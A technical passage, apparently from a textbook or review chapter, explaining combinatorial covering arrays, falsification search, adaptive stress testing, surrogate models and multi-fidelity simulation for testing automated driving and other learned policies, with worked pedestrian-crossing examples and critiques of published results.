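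Emulating every tool, as AISI did, is the safest way to test such behaviour, because no command can reach a real system. But it gives the agent more chances to notice that something is wrong, because a language model has to invent every web page and error message. A copy of real software on an isolated network is more convincing, but the test is safe only if the isolation holds.

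## Covering combinations of test conditions

Ten test conditions with four possible values each, such as four kinds of weather and four kinds of road, give $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ combinations. At one minute per simulated run, testing each once would take almost two years. But the ten conditions form only 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, so there are 720 pairs of values to test. A single run tests 45 of these because it sets a value for every condition.

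Combinatorial testing covers every combination of two, three or slightly more conditions and leaves most combinations of all the conditions untested. This works if failures depend on only a few conditions at a time. There is good evidence that they do in conventional software, but much less for learned policies in closed loop.

### From the operating domain to concrete values

The tester first has to decide which conditions to list. For an automated car, the list starts from the operational design domain, the conditions in which the developer declares that the system can drive. The tester then has to turn this declaration into runs that a simulator can execute. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most common way to classify scenarios is still as functional, logical and concrete. It also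 found that earlier reviews agreed that there was a lack of standard measures of how good or relevant a scenario is.

ComOpT, an open-source tool for testing automated driving software, goes through similar levels. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021) describe the process in *ComOpT* as follows.

1. **Operating domain.** The tester chooses a map, in their case part of San Francisco. It has straight lanes, T-junctions and four-way junctions, so the tester rules out roundabouts.
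2. **Abstract scenario.** The software picks one value from each category, for example cloudy weather, a T-junction and a left turn.
3. **Parameter ranges.** Each value stands for a range of simulator settings. "Cloudy" means cloudiness from 0.3 to 1, rain up to 0.1 and fog up to 0.3.
4. **Concrete values.** The software finds a matching junction on the map and picks a number from each range, usually at random.

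Combinatorial testing works on the abstract scenarios, because it needs a short list of values for each condition, or factor. It can guarantee a test in cloudy weather at a T-junction, but not a test of every amount of fog that "cloudy" allows.

### Covering arrays

A covering array of strength $t$ is a list of tests in which every combination of values of any $t$ factors appears at least once. For three on/off factors, four tests are enough to cover all pairs. Lei, Kacker and colleagues, in *IPOG*, write these tests as 000, 011, 101 and 110. Applied to the pedestrian example, they might be:

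| Test | Rain | Darkness | Parked van |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

Any two columns of the table contain all four combinations of yes and no. Testing every combination of the three conditions would take eight runs, and the four that the table omits include the one with rain, darkness and a van together. A policy that fails only when all three occur would pass every test in the table.

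The reduction in the number of tests is much larger with more factors. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a word processor with ten on/off text settings, such as bold and italic. The settings have 1,024 possible combinations, but 13 tests cover every combination of values for any three settings. There are 960 of these three-way combinations and each test covers 120, so at least eight tests are needed.

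For $n$ factors with $v$ values each, the number of tests grows roughly in proportion to $v^t \log n$. Adding factors is therefore cheap, and going from 10 factors to 100 only about doubles the number of tests. Adding values is expensive. Doubling the values per factor multiplies the number of tests by about eight at strength 3. Raising the strength by one multiplies it by about $v$. For ten factors with four values each, the numbers are:

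| Strength | Combinations to cover | Minimum number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 16 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 64 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 256 |
| 5 | 258,048 | 1,024 |
| 6 | 860,160 | 4,096 |

Covering every combination of any $t$ factors takes at least $4^t$ tests, because the factors have that many combinations and a test can contain only one of them. Actual arrays are usually larger. Kuhn and colleagues need 151 tests to cover all triples in this case, and more than 900 if they choose the tests at random. But 151 random tests would already cover about 91% of the triples on average, so the array's advantage over the same number of random tests is only the other 9%.

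### Building an array with IPOG

IPOG, the algorithm of Lei and colleagues, builds an array by adding one factor at a time. Their worked example has three factors with two values each and a fourth with three, and the aim is to cover every combination of values for any three factors. The example fits the pedestrian test if the fourth factor is a slow, medium or fast walking speed.

1. **Start with the first three factors.** The algorithm lists all eight combinations of rain, darkness and van.
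2. **Extend the existing tests.** It gives each of the eight tests a walking speed, always choosing the one that covers the most new triples. The fourth test has darkness and a van but no rain. A slow pedestrian adds three new triples to it, while a medium one would add only two, because an earlier test already combines no rain, a van and medium speed. After this step, the tests cover 24 of the 36 triples that involve walking speed.
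3. **Add tests for the rest.** One missing triple is rain, daylight and a slow pedestrian. The algorithm adds a test with these values and leaves the van undecided. It later puts a van in this test to cover another missing triple (daylight, a van and a slow pedestrian). Six new tests cover everything that was missing.
4. **Repeat for the next factor**, if there is one.

The result is 14 tests instead of the 24 possible combinations. IPOG takes the best option at each step, which doesn't always lead to the shortest list. Here, 12 tests would be enough. The tester could run the four tests in the earlier table with a slow pedestrian, swap every yes and no and run them with a medium pedestrian, then run either set of four with a fast pedestrian.

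### Combinations that cannot occur

Some combinations are impossible. In the word processor, text can't be both subscript and superscript, but an array that covers all triples and ignores this constraint has at least two tests that switch both on. These tests can't run, and the other triples in them may not appear in any other test. *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (2019) warns that ignoring such constraints produces many invalid tests and makes the method less effective than people expect.

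In *Constraint Handling In Combinatorial Test Generation Using Forbidden Tuples*, Kacker, Kuhn and Lei distinguish two general ways for a test generation algorithm to handle constraints. The algorithm can use a constraint solver to check each test against the constraints, or it can keep a list of forbidden combinations and avoid them. In *An Efficient Algorithm for Constraint Handling in Combinatorial Test Generation*, Kacker presents IPOG-C, a version of IPOG that handles constraints.

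Because IPOG adds one factor at a time, it can choose a value that is allowed now but leaves no allowed value for a later factor. *High-level Constraint Support For Combinatorial Testing* calls this a future conflict. Suppose one rule forbids pedestrians on motorways and another forbids a 120 km/h limit on city streets. Neither rule prevents IPOG from combining a pedestrian with a 120 km/h limit, but if it then has to choose between a motorway and a city street, both are forbidden. To avoid this, it has to check whether a partial test can still be completed, or work out in advance that the pedestrian and the 120 km/h limit exclude each other.

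A wrong constraint can do more harm than a missing one because it removes possible situations from the test without warning, while a missing constraint produces a test that visibly can't run. People sometimes walk on motorways, for example after their car has broken down, and a tester who adopted the rule above would never test for them.

### Why a few factors may be enough

The argument for covering small combinations comes from NIST studies of real software failures between 1999 and 2004. Kuhn and colleagues report results for medical devices, a web browser, a server and a distributed database at NASA. In the NASA system, a single value was enough to trigger 67% of the failures. Combinations of at most two values accounted for 93%, and combinations of at most three for 98%. The cumulative percentages for the other systems rose in a similar way, reaching 100% with combinations of four to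 six values.

Most failures involve one or two factors, and progressively fewer involve three or more, a pattern NIST calls the interaction rule. NIST's *Combinatorial testing* adds that nobody has since found a failure involving more than six factors. Testing only pairs of factors isn't enough for critical software because, according to Kuhn and colleagues, it may miss 10% to 40% of faults or more.

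The way ordinary programs are written helps explain the rule. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of faulty code that runs only if the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300. For a failure to need seven factors, a programmer would typically have to make the faulty code depend on seven separate conditions, which is unusual.

If no failure involves more than $t$ factors, a covering array of strength $t$ is in some sense as good as testing every combination. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes tests of all combinations of four to six factors as "effectively exhaustive", but acknowledges that they aren't guaranteed to find every defect. One reason for caution is that the failure data includes only failures that somebody noticed and explained. A failure that depends on eight conditions might be too rare to be reported, or too hard to trace.

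### Applying the rule to learned policies

NIST's *Autonomous Systems* extends the argument to self-driving cars, and suggests that testing all combinations of five to seven factors can provide high assurance. It attributes a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode to four factors: the truck's white color, its height, its angle to the car, and a brightly lit sky. The crash fits the rule, but the number of factors depends on how the investigator describes the crash. Adding the car's speed and the position of the sun would make six. The same page calls testing systems that include neural networks an unsolved problem.

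A neural network's output depends on all the pixels at once, with no separate branch of code for a white truck against a bright sky. "Bright sky" is a person's summary of thousands of pixels. A few such summaries may still explain most failures, but the NIST data can't establish this because it comes from conventional software.

Continuous values cause another problem, even if the rule holds. Suppose a tester runs the original pedestrian scenario at walking speeds of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 m/s, changing only the walking speed. The crude policy passes all three tests. At 0.5 m/s the car has gone by before the pedestrian arrives, and at 1.5 and 3 m/s the car stops in time. But at 1.2 m/s the car hits the pedestrian at about 4.5 m/s. The policy fails at all walking speeds from about 0.6 to 1.3 m/s, which includes a normal walking pace. Changing one factor is enough to reveal this failure, but at this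 distance and approach speed, even an array that covered every combination of the chosen values would miss it. The tester can add more values or search between them, as the next section describes.

The order of the tests can matter too. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, in *Ordered t-way Combinations for Testing State-based Systems*, give an example in which six tests cover all pairs of four on/off factors but still miss a fault. One factor sets whether the program reads or writes a file, and another sets whether it starts at the beginning or continues from the last position. The fault appears only if the program fills the file and then tries to continue writing at the end. In the original order, the test that continues writing comes before the one that fills the file, so the fault doesn't show. Swapping the two tests exposes it.

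Covering every ordered sequence of $s$ combinations provably requires $s$ complete covering arrays, one after another. For sequences of two, this means 12 tests instead of six. A driving simulator usually resets between runs, so the order that matters is that of events within a run. A pedestrian who steps out, turns back and steps out again poses a different problem from one who crosses without stopping. Order may also matter in a conversation with a language-model agent, since cancelling a purchase and then changing its delivery address is different from changing the address first. Covering the order of events does not cover their timing, and in the original pedestrian example a delay of 0.3 s was enough to change the verdict.

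A covering array guarantees only one run per combination, so it can easily miss an intermittent failure. If a combination makes the policy fail 20% of the time, 14 runs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Running each of NIST's 13 tests 14 times takes 182 runs, which is manageable. With ten factors of four values each, an array of strength 6 would need at least 57,344 runs.

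### What studies of learned components found

Most of the evidence on learned components concerns image classifiers and their training data. Lanus and Freeman's *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* summarises several studies that compared the combinations in a model's training set with those in the data the model later received.

In one study, a model trained to classify images of aircraft in Southern California did worse on images from Northern California, while a model trained on the northern images did equally well on the southern ones. The northern images contained 10% more of the southern images' pairs of conditions than the southern images contained of the northern images' pairs. These results are consistent with missing combinations causing errors, although the regions may also differ in other ways.

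On a modified version of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, models did better on test images whose combinations all appeared in the training data than on images with new combinations. Another study retrained a model after adding a few images from the place where it would be used. Choosing images that filled gaps in coverage gave higher accuracy than choosing the same number at random.

Lanus and Freeman also describe a way to find out which factors affect a model's performance. Researchers remove one combination from the training data, train a new model, and compare its results on test images with and without that combination. For aircraft in satellite images, the image resolution, type of landscape and hour of day affected both how many aircraft the model detected and how many of its detections were correct. The season affected only how many it detected, and one measure of the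 camera's viewing angle affected neither. A tester could then drop factors that make no difference.

These studies support the idea that combinations of conditions affect learned models, but they don't show that failures involve at most six factors. They also test classifiers on fixed images, so they can't show how often a wrong classification leads to a crash. Lanus and Freeman add that how often a combination appears in the training data affects learned models, while the early coverage measures recorded only whether it appeared.

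### Covering arrays followed by a search: Sim-ATAV

In *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) applied covering arrays to a complete driving system in closed loop. Their framework, Sim-ATAV, tested a car that used a neural network to detect objects in camera images and a simple controller to brake or steer away from them. The car drove down a one-way street with parked cars on both sides while a pedestrian walked out between two vehicles and then turned back.

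Tuncali and colleagues varied 16 factors. Twelve had five values each: the colours and models of five vehicles, and the colours of the pedestrian's shirt and trousers. Fog was either present or absent. The pedestrian's speed and the starting positions of two cars were continuous, so the covering array used four values of each. This gives 31.25 billion combinations but only 2,562 pairs of values from different factors, and 47 tests covered all the pairs.

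They then compared three methods, running 20 trials of 200 simulations for each. The first chose every scenario at random. The other two ran the 47 tests in the covering array, then used the remaining 153 simulations to vary the continuous factors in the most promising ones. One varied them at random, and the other used simulated annealing, a search that uses earlier results to choose the next values. The aim was to find runs on the boundary between safe and unsafe, such as a near miss or a collision at very low speed. On average, the covering array with simulated annealing came closest to this boundary, followed by the covering array with random variation.

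In one test from the covering array, the detector failed to recognise a white vehicle ahead, but the car steered around it and passed. When the search changed the continuous factors and kept the colours and models the same, it found a failure that the array had missed, in which the car drove into the back of the vehicle.

The comparison doesn't show how much the covering array contributed, because both of the better methods also concentrated on promising cases and the purely random method didn't. A fairer comparison would have started with 47 random tests and then continued with the same search. Tuncali and colleagues also say that it was relatively easy to make their simple controller fail, so the results measure success at finding boundary cases, not rare failures.

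### Covering arrays on Apollo: ComOpT

Li and colleagues used ComOpT to test version 6 of Baidu's Apollo software. The simulator supplied the positions of other road users, so the test covered planning and control but not perception.

ComOpT keeps a table for every pair of categories and always chooses the scenario that fills the most empty cells. In a small example with three kinds of weather, two kinds of road and three manoeuvres, there are 21 pairs of values. One is impossible, since a car can't turn left on a straight road, which leaves 20. The first scenario, driving straight along a straight road in sunshine, fills three cells. A U-turn at a T-junction in the rain then fills three more.

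To test Apollo, Li and colleagues generated 15 abstract scenarios and ran three concrete versions of each. Their software then modified scenarios by adding a vehicle timed to get in the car's way.

| Scenarios | Total | With any problem | Collision or too close | Other problems, such as harsh braking or a missed turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45 | 39 | 5 | 39 |
| With added vehicles | 273 | 243 | 130 | 225 |

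The safety-critical problems came mostly from the added vehicles. They occurred in 48% of the modified scenarios and 11% of the originals. Li and colleagues didn't compare their 15 scenarios with 15 random ones, so the results don't show whether covering pairs helped. Some problems arose because the simulator's map didn't match Apollo's, and these may be spurious. Others look like real faults, such as missing a simple right turn because the car hadn't changed lanes first, or running a red light when it had room to stop.

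NIST quotes a more direct comparison of test methods by Klück and colleagues (2023). In their experiments on automated driving systems, tests covering all triples found every type of fault they were looking for, while random and search-based testing didn't do so in every experiment. All three methods found some faulty behaviour. This is the best evidence here that covering arrays find a wider variety of faults in driving systems, though it doesn't show how many factors a learned policy's failures involve.

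### Measuring the coverage of existing tests

Many organisations already have a large set of tests and don't want to replace it. They can measure how many combinations it covers and add tests for the missing ones. Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, define two measures that can give very different results. Their example has four tests of four on/off factors:

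| Test | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The four factors form six pairs, each with four combinations of values, for a total of 24. The tests contain 19 of these combinations, so total coverage is 79%. But only two of the six pairs (b with d, and c with d) have all four combinations, so simple coverage is 33%. Anyone reporting a coverage figure should therefore state which measure they used.

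The same team applied these measures to more than 7,000 tests of spacecraft software with 82 input variables. Engineers had designed the tests carefully but without trying to cover combinations. The tests contained every combination of values for 82% of the pairs of variables, and at least three quarters of the combinations for about 98% of the pairs, so even a very large set of expert tests can miss some combinations.

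The measures also show a weakness in testing a robot by changing one condition at a time, such as first the lighting, then the position of an object, then the wording of the instruction. This is a natural way to test, but for on/off factors it always covers 75% of pairs and 50% of triples, however many factors there are. The missing 25% of pairs are those in which both conditions change.

However, a test set with higher coverage doesn't always find more faults. Kuhn and his co-authors cite a study of five programs with 128 planted faults, in which changing one factor at a time found as many faults as covering all pairs and needed fewer tests.

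### The limits of full coverage

In closed-loop testing, a test can include a condition that the policy never encounters. Suppose a scenario combines fog with a pedestrian who steps out from behind the third parked car. If the policy crashes into the first car or stops there for good, the run ends before the pedestrian steps out. The combination still counts as covered in the array. The tester can avoid this by calculating coverage from a record of the conditions the policy encountered.

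A failed run also doesn't identify which combination caused the failure. Suppose only test 2 of the four pedestrian tests fails, which has darkness and a van but no rain. Each of its three values also appears in a test that passed, so no single value is the cause if failures are consistent. But its three pairs appear in no other test, so any of them could be. Running the same scenario with rain helps, because a second failure would suggest that the cause is the combination of darkness and the van. In Sim-ATAV, each test contains 120 pairs, which makes the cause much harder to find. Lanus and Freeman suggest choosing further tests in response to each failure, or using special arrays designed to locate faults, but they know of no study that has applied such methods to systems with learned components.

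The tester also needs an oracle that works for every test. Kuhn and colleagues note that generating 1,000 tests is of little help if nobody knows the correct result of each. A collision is easy to detect under any conditions, but it is harder to decide whether a car should have slowed down in light fog with a cyclist nearby. Tests that check only for collisions may therefore cover every combination of conditions and still miss a lot of poor driving.

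The share of tests that fail does not estimate how often the policy would fail on the road. In a typical array that includes fog as an on/off factor, about half of the tests have fog, but far fewer real journeys do. A policy that fails only in fog could fail half of the tests and still drive safely on most days, while one that fails only in ordinary daylight traffic could fail the same share and be much more dangerous.

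## Searching for failures on a limited budget

A covering array fixes every test in advance, whereas a search uses the results so far to choose the next scenario. The search can start from a covering array, as Sim-ATAV does, or from random scenarios, and then use the remaining runs to test scenarios similar to those where the policy came closest to failing.

Corso and colleagues divide safety validation into three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. The methods in this section serve the first two. The first task is called falsification because a single failed run disproves the claim that the policy always meets its requirement.

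### Turning the verdict into a number

A pass-or-fail verdict gives a search nothing to follow until it has found a failure. Search methods therefore use a robustness value $\rho$, which Baheri and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Joint Falsification and Fidelity Settings Optimization for Validation of Safety-Critical Systems*, define as positive if a run meets the safety requirement and negative if it violates it. Falsification then becomes a minimisation problem:

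$$e^* = \arg\min_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \rho(e),$$

where $e$ is a scenario and $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of allowed scenarios. The oracle in the pedestrian example requires 1 m of clearance, so $\rho$ can be the smallest distance between car and pedestrian, minus 1 m.

At the original distance and approach speed, the crude policy passed at walking speeds of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 m/s but failed at speeds in between. A simple search finds those failures in two more rounds. These figures are for a car assumed to be 4.5 m long.

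| Round | Walking speed | What happens | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 m/s | Car passes 1.3 m from the pedestrian | +0.3 |
| 1 | 1.5 m/s | Car stops 3.75 m away | +2.75 |
| 1 | 3 m/s | Car stops about 14 m away | +12.9 |
| 2 | 1 m/s | Collision at 10 m/s | −1 |
| 3 | 0.75 m/s | Car passes 0.4 m from the pedestrian | −0.6 |
| 3 | 1.25 m/s | Collision at 2 m/s | −1 |

All three runs in round 1 pass, but the two slower pedestrians give much lower values than the fast one. In round 2, the tester tries the midpoint between those two slower speeds, and the car hits the pedestrian without braking. In round 3, the tester tries the two speeds halfway between that failure and the passes on either side. Both fail, so after six runs the tester knows that the fault affects a range of ordinary walking speeds.

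The score is still −1 for every collision, whether the car is travelling at 2 m/s or 10 m/s. Adding the speed at the closest point as a second score separates slow collisions from fast ones. Abrupt changes in outcome are a harder problem. If a detector misses pedestrians only when they wear one colour of coat, the scores from runs with other colours don't help guide the search towards the failure.

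### Evolutionary search

Halving an interval works for one parameter, but to vary several at once, many testers use an evolutionary search, which improves a population of scenarios over many generations. In each generation, the search picks parents with low robustness values, mixes their parameters (crossover), makes small random changes (mutation), runs the offspring and keeps the most promising scenarios.

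Crossover can produce a failure from two parents that both passed. Suppose one parent is the original scenario, in which the car approaches at 10 m/s, the pedestrian sets off when the car is 30 m away and walks at 1.5 m/s, and the clearance is 3.75 m. In the other, the car approaches at 8 m/s, the pedestrian sets off when the car is 26 m away and walks at 1.2 m/s, and the clearance is 2 m. Crossover swaps the two approach speeds. The slower car is now 30 m away when the pedestrian sets off, and it stops 10 m short of the crossing line. The faster car is only 26 m away when the pedestrian sets off. It is 1 m from the crossing line when the pedestrian steps into its path, and it hits the pedestrian at about 9 m/s.

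NSGA-II, a common genetic algorithm, handles several scores by favouring scenarios that no other scenario beats on all of them. With distance and speed as the scores, it can keep both a near miss at high speed and a slow collision. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) lists other methods, including tree search, reinforcement learning and cross-entropy optimisation, which repeatedly shifts the distribution of scenarios towards the worst ones found.

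### Adaptive stress testing

The searches above set a scenario's parameters before the run starts. In adaptive stress testing, a learned adversary instead chooses a disturbance at every step, such as a change in the pedestrian's speed or an error in the car's sensors. It is trained to cause the most likely failure.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, describe the adversary's reward. Without an optional term that gives hints at each step, it is

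$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the run has reached a failure,} \\ -\alpha - \beta D & \text{if the run ends without a failure,} \\ -g(a) & \text{at every other step.} \end{cases}$$

The large constant $\alpha$ makes any run that ends in failure score better than any run that doesn't. $D$ measures how far a run was from failing, such as the final distance between car and pedestrian, and it guides the adversary early in training. The penalty $g(a)$ is higher for a less likely disturbance $a$. Ideally it is $-\log P(a)$, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total penalty ranks whole runs by their likelihood.

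With $\alpha = 10{,}000$ and $\beta = 1{,}000$, a run that ends with the car 3.75 m away receives a reward of −13,750, minus small penalties for its disturbances. A failure that needs two disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each has a penalty of 4.6, while one that needs a single disturbance with a probability of 0.001 has a penalty of 6.9, so the adversary gets a higher reward for the first.

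*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) used these constants to test a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The car followed a version of IDM that ignored pedestrians until they were in the road, much like the crude policy. In the first and third of three set-ups, the adversary made a pedestrian turn towards the car, so the pedestrian was to blame. In the second, the pedestrian crossed almost normally and the car reacted too late. A possible fix for that failure is to make the car watch people beyond the kerb.

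Koren and colleagues report that training the adversary with deep reinforcement learning took less than 1% of the simulator steps that tree search needed. Their figures support this for two set-ups, but in the one where the car was at fault, deep reinforcement learning took 800,000 steps, 43% of the 1.85 million for tree search. They also calculated the tree-search counts by multiplying the average for one run by 100, to represent the number needed for confidence in the result.

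The "most likely" failure depends on the probability model. Koren and colleagues assumed that pedestrians on average hold their course, with normally distributed deviations. They also replaced the penalty $-\log P(a)$ with $\log(1 + M)$, where $M$ is roughly the number of standard deviations from the average. A single deviation of three standard deviations has a penalty of 1.4, while three deviations of one standard deviation have a total penalty of 2.1. Under the normal distribution, the three small deviations are about 20 times as likely as the large one, so minimizing the total penalty can select the less likely failure.

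Adaptive stress testing has been useful outside research. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that the method found several kinds of near mid-air collision in a prototype of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X. The results went to the development team and contributed to the system's certification case.

### Failures that are the policy's fault

An adversary that is rewarded for any collision may send a pedestrian into the side of a stationary car. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, changed the reward so that a collision counts only if the car behaved improperly first. They defined improper behavior using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that specifies a safe distance and how a driver must respond when that distance is no longer kept.

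If a car reacts instantly to a pedestrian in front of it, the safe distance is $v^2/2b$, where $v$ is the car's speed and $b$ is the braking rate the rules require, about 6.9 m/s². At 10 m/s, this distance is 7.3 m. When the pedestrian walks at 1.25 m/s, the crude policy is still driving at full speed 6 m from the crossing line, with the pedestrian about to step into its path. The collision is the car's fault because 6 m is less than the safe distance.

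Under the ordinary reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. When the reward included the rules, the car behaved improperly in every collision found, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. In one collision, sensor noise kept the car from stopping at all for a pedestrian in front of it. But under the rules, the car can be at fault only once a collision is imminent, so a search using this reward can miss cases where the car approached a crowded crossing too fast.

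### Surrogates and DreamTest

A surrogate is a model that predicts a simulation's outcome using little computation, so the search can screen thousands of scenarios and simulate only a few. The simplest kind fits a curve to earlier results. A quadratic curve fitted to the three runs in round 1 of the pedestrian search predicts a clearance of about 2 m at a walking speed of 1 m/s, but the car hits the pedestrian when that scenario is simulated. A tester who trusted this prediction would skip the run that reveals the fault. A surrogate should therefore also estimate the uncertainty of its predictions, so that scenarios with uncertain predictions are still simulated.

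Most surrogates predict the outcome directly from the scenario's parameters. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a world model to predict the whole run. The method tests policies trained by reinforcement learning and has four steps.

1. **Learn from the training log.** The log contains the observations, actions, rewards and outcome of every episode the policy played during its training. The world model learns both how the environment responds and how the policy acts.
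2. **Imagine the run.** Given only a new configuration, such as the shape of a road, the model repeatedly predicts the policy's next action and the next state. It does this several times for each configuration.
3. **Score the configuration.** At each imagined step, the model predicts the probability that the run ends there and the chance that such an ending would be a failure. DreamTest multiplies the two, adds the products over the run and averages the totals.
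4. **Confirm the result.** The simulator runs the 50 configurations that the search selects.

Xu and colleagues tested a car that had to park, a simulated humanoid that had to stay upright, and DonkeyCar, which drives from camera images. They paired each surrogate with three search methods: ranking a pool of 3,000 new configurations, a genetic algorithm, and hill climbing. The table shows the average number of new failures among the 50 confirmed runs for each surrogate with its best search method.

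| Task | DreamTest | Best other surrogate | Best method without a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 | 0.7 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 | 4.0 |
| DonkeyCar | 12.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |

Both surrogate columns use groups of ten models. DreamTest's lead on the humanoid task could be due to chance ($p = 0.10$), but its leads on the other two tasks are statistically significant.

Predicting how a run will unfold matters most when failure depends on what happens during it. On DonkeyCar, DreamTest scored 0.393 on a measure of ranking quality where 1 is perfect, while a classifier that used the same trained model without predicting any steps scored 0.177. On the humanoid task, the two scored almost the same, probably because the starting posture largely determines whether the robot falls.

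The imagined runs are far from exact. On DonkeyCar, the imagined car sometimes drives on past the point where the real one crashed, which pushes failure scores towards zero. The scores can still rank risky roads above safe ones, which is all the search needs, but a score of 0.3 does not mean a 30% chance of failure.

The training log also comes from earlier versions of the policy. When Xu and colleagues reran logged DonkeyCar configurations with the finished policy, 10% had a different outcome. The method requires such a log, so it doesn't directly suit a driving model trained only on recordings of human drivers.

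Training one world model takes between 20 minutes and an hour, and a group of ten takes ten times as long. Ranking 3,000 configurations then takes about 30 seconds. The training is worthwhile if each simulated run is slow or the final test uses a physical robot, but much less so if the simulator finishes a run in milliseconds.

### SimFusion: choosing a simulator for each scenario

Multi-fidelity methods search with simulators that differ in realism and in how much compute they need. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that decides for each scenario whether a low-compute simulator is good enough. It predicts whether the low-compute and high-compute simulators would produce the same test result, without having to predict that result.

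The experiments used two driving systems that also run on real research vehicles. Autoware Mini had to brake for a crossing pedestrian and handle a car cutting in, with CARLA as the detailed simulator. FrenetiX had to change lanes on a motorway, with BeamNG as the detailed simulator. The simpler simulators gave the driving systems perfect information about other road users and simplified the cars' motion, but they were only 1.8 to 4 times as fast.

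SimFusion first runs a sample of scenarios in both a low-compute and a high-compute simulator, and trains a classifier to predict from a scenario's parameters whether the two will agree. An evolutionary search then generates new scenarios. Each one runs in the low-compute simulator if the classifier's estimated probability of agreement is above 0.8, and in the high-compute simulator otherwise. The resulting score guides the next generation of scenarios. At the end, SimFusion uses the high-compute simulator to check the failures found in the low-compute one.

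#### How well the simulators agreed

In 592 scenarios run in both simulators, the verdicts agreed 78.5% of the time for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. Nearly all of this agreement was on passes; only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both simulators. Because most scenarios pass, a high agreement rate is easy to achieve. By the study's figures, a simulator that passed every scenario would have agreed with the more resource-intensive one in at least 82% of the Autoware Mini scenarios and 74% of the FrenetiX ones.

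The low-compute simulators detected only 11.3% and 25.4% of the failures seen in the high-compute ones. Sorokin and colleagues give the lower figure for Autoware Mini and the higher one for FrenetiX, but the numbers fit the agreement rates only if these labels are swapped. The same numbers also imply that the low-compute simulators produced more spurious failures than missed ones, which contradicts the paper's text. Either way, the low-compute simulators missed about three quarters of the failures or more.

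#### What SimFusion found

Each method searched for 3 hours in the pedestrian scenario, 2.5 hours in the cut-in scenario and 6 hours in the motorway scenario. The table gives the average number of failures confirmed in the compute-intensive simulator over six such searches.

| Method | Pedestrian | Cut-in | Motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap simulator only | 16.7 | 0 | 6.2 |
| Costly simulator only | 76.2 | 128.7 | 16.2 |
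| Surrogate and costly simulator | 164.0 | 87.7 | 36.5 |
| SimFusion | 246.8 | 177.3 | 43.8 |

Averaged over the three scenarios, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the compute-intensive simulator alone and 1.6 times as many as the surrogate method. It also used 31% fewer compute-intensive runs during the search, not counting the runs needed to confirm failures afterwards. In the pedestrian scenario, the six SimFusion campaigns produced 1,481 confirmed failures from 1,447 compute-intensive runs, so at least 34 failures must have needed an extra run.

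SimFusion found more failures mainly because a much larger share of its tests failed, 60% against 20% for the slower simulator alone in the pedestrian scenario. It ran only 14% more tests than the slower simulator in that scenario, and slightly fewer in the cut-in scenario. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that each simulator scores tests differently, so using both can lead the search to failures that one alone would not.

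The SimFusion paper attributes the gains to the classifier, because SimFusion found 17% more failures for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX than a version that picked the simulator at random. But the same comparison suggests that most of the gain came from mixing the simulators. If SimFusion's 43.8 motorway failures are 22% more than random choice would find, random choice would find about 36, more than twice the 16.2 found with the more compute-intensive simulator.

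The initial paired runs also take time, 7.4 hours for Autoware Mini. Spread over six campaigns, they raise the time per confirmed pedestrian failure from 44 to 62 seconds. A tester who ran only one campaign would need about 150 seconds per failure, slightly more than with the slower simulator alone. The method therefore saves time when the tester can reuse the classifier.

#### The failures it missed

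Sorokin and colleagues also reran a sample of the scenarios that had passed in SimFusion's faster simulator. In the slower simulator, 20% of the sampled pedestrian scenarios and 16% of the motorway ones failed. SimFusion is good at finding failures for engineers to study, but a pass in its faster simulator is weak evidence that a scenario is safe. Raising the threshold above 0.8 would send more scenarios to the slower simulator and miss fewer failures, but the search would take longer. Testers can also use part of the budget to rerun a random sample of passes, as Sorokin and colleagues did, and report how many fail.

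#### Other ways to combine simulators

Baheri and Kochenderfer propose adjusting the low-fidelity simulator during the search so that its trajectories match those of the high-fidelity one more closely. Their work is theoretical, and its guarantees assume that small changes in a scenario cause only small changes in its score. This assumption fails when a detector suddenly loses a pedestrian. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) describes methods that treat real trials as an additional level of testing that takes more resources than simulation, and that weigh the resources each level needs when choosing the next test.

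### Many failures from one fault

Every failure in the pedestrian search happens because the policy ignores the pedestrian until they step into its path. The engineers could find hundreds of failures at slightly different walking speeds without learning anything new. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes this as a general drawback of falsification, which tends to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or most severe one.

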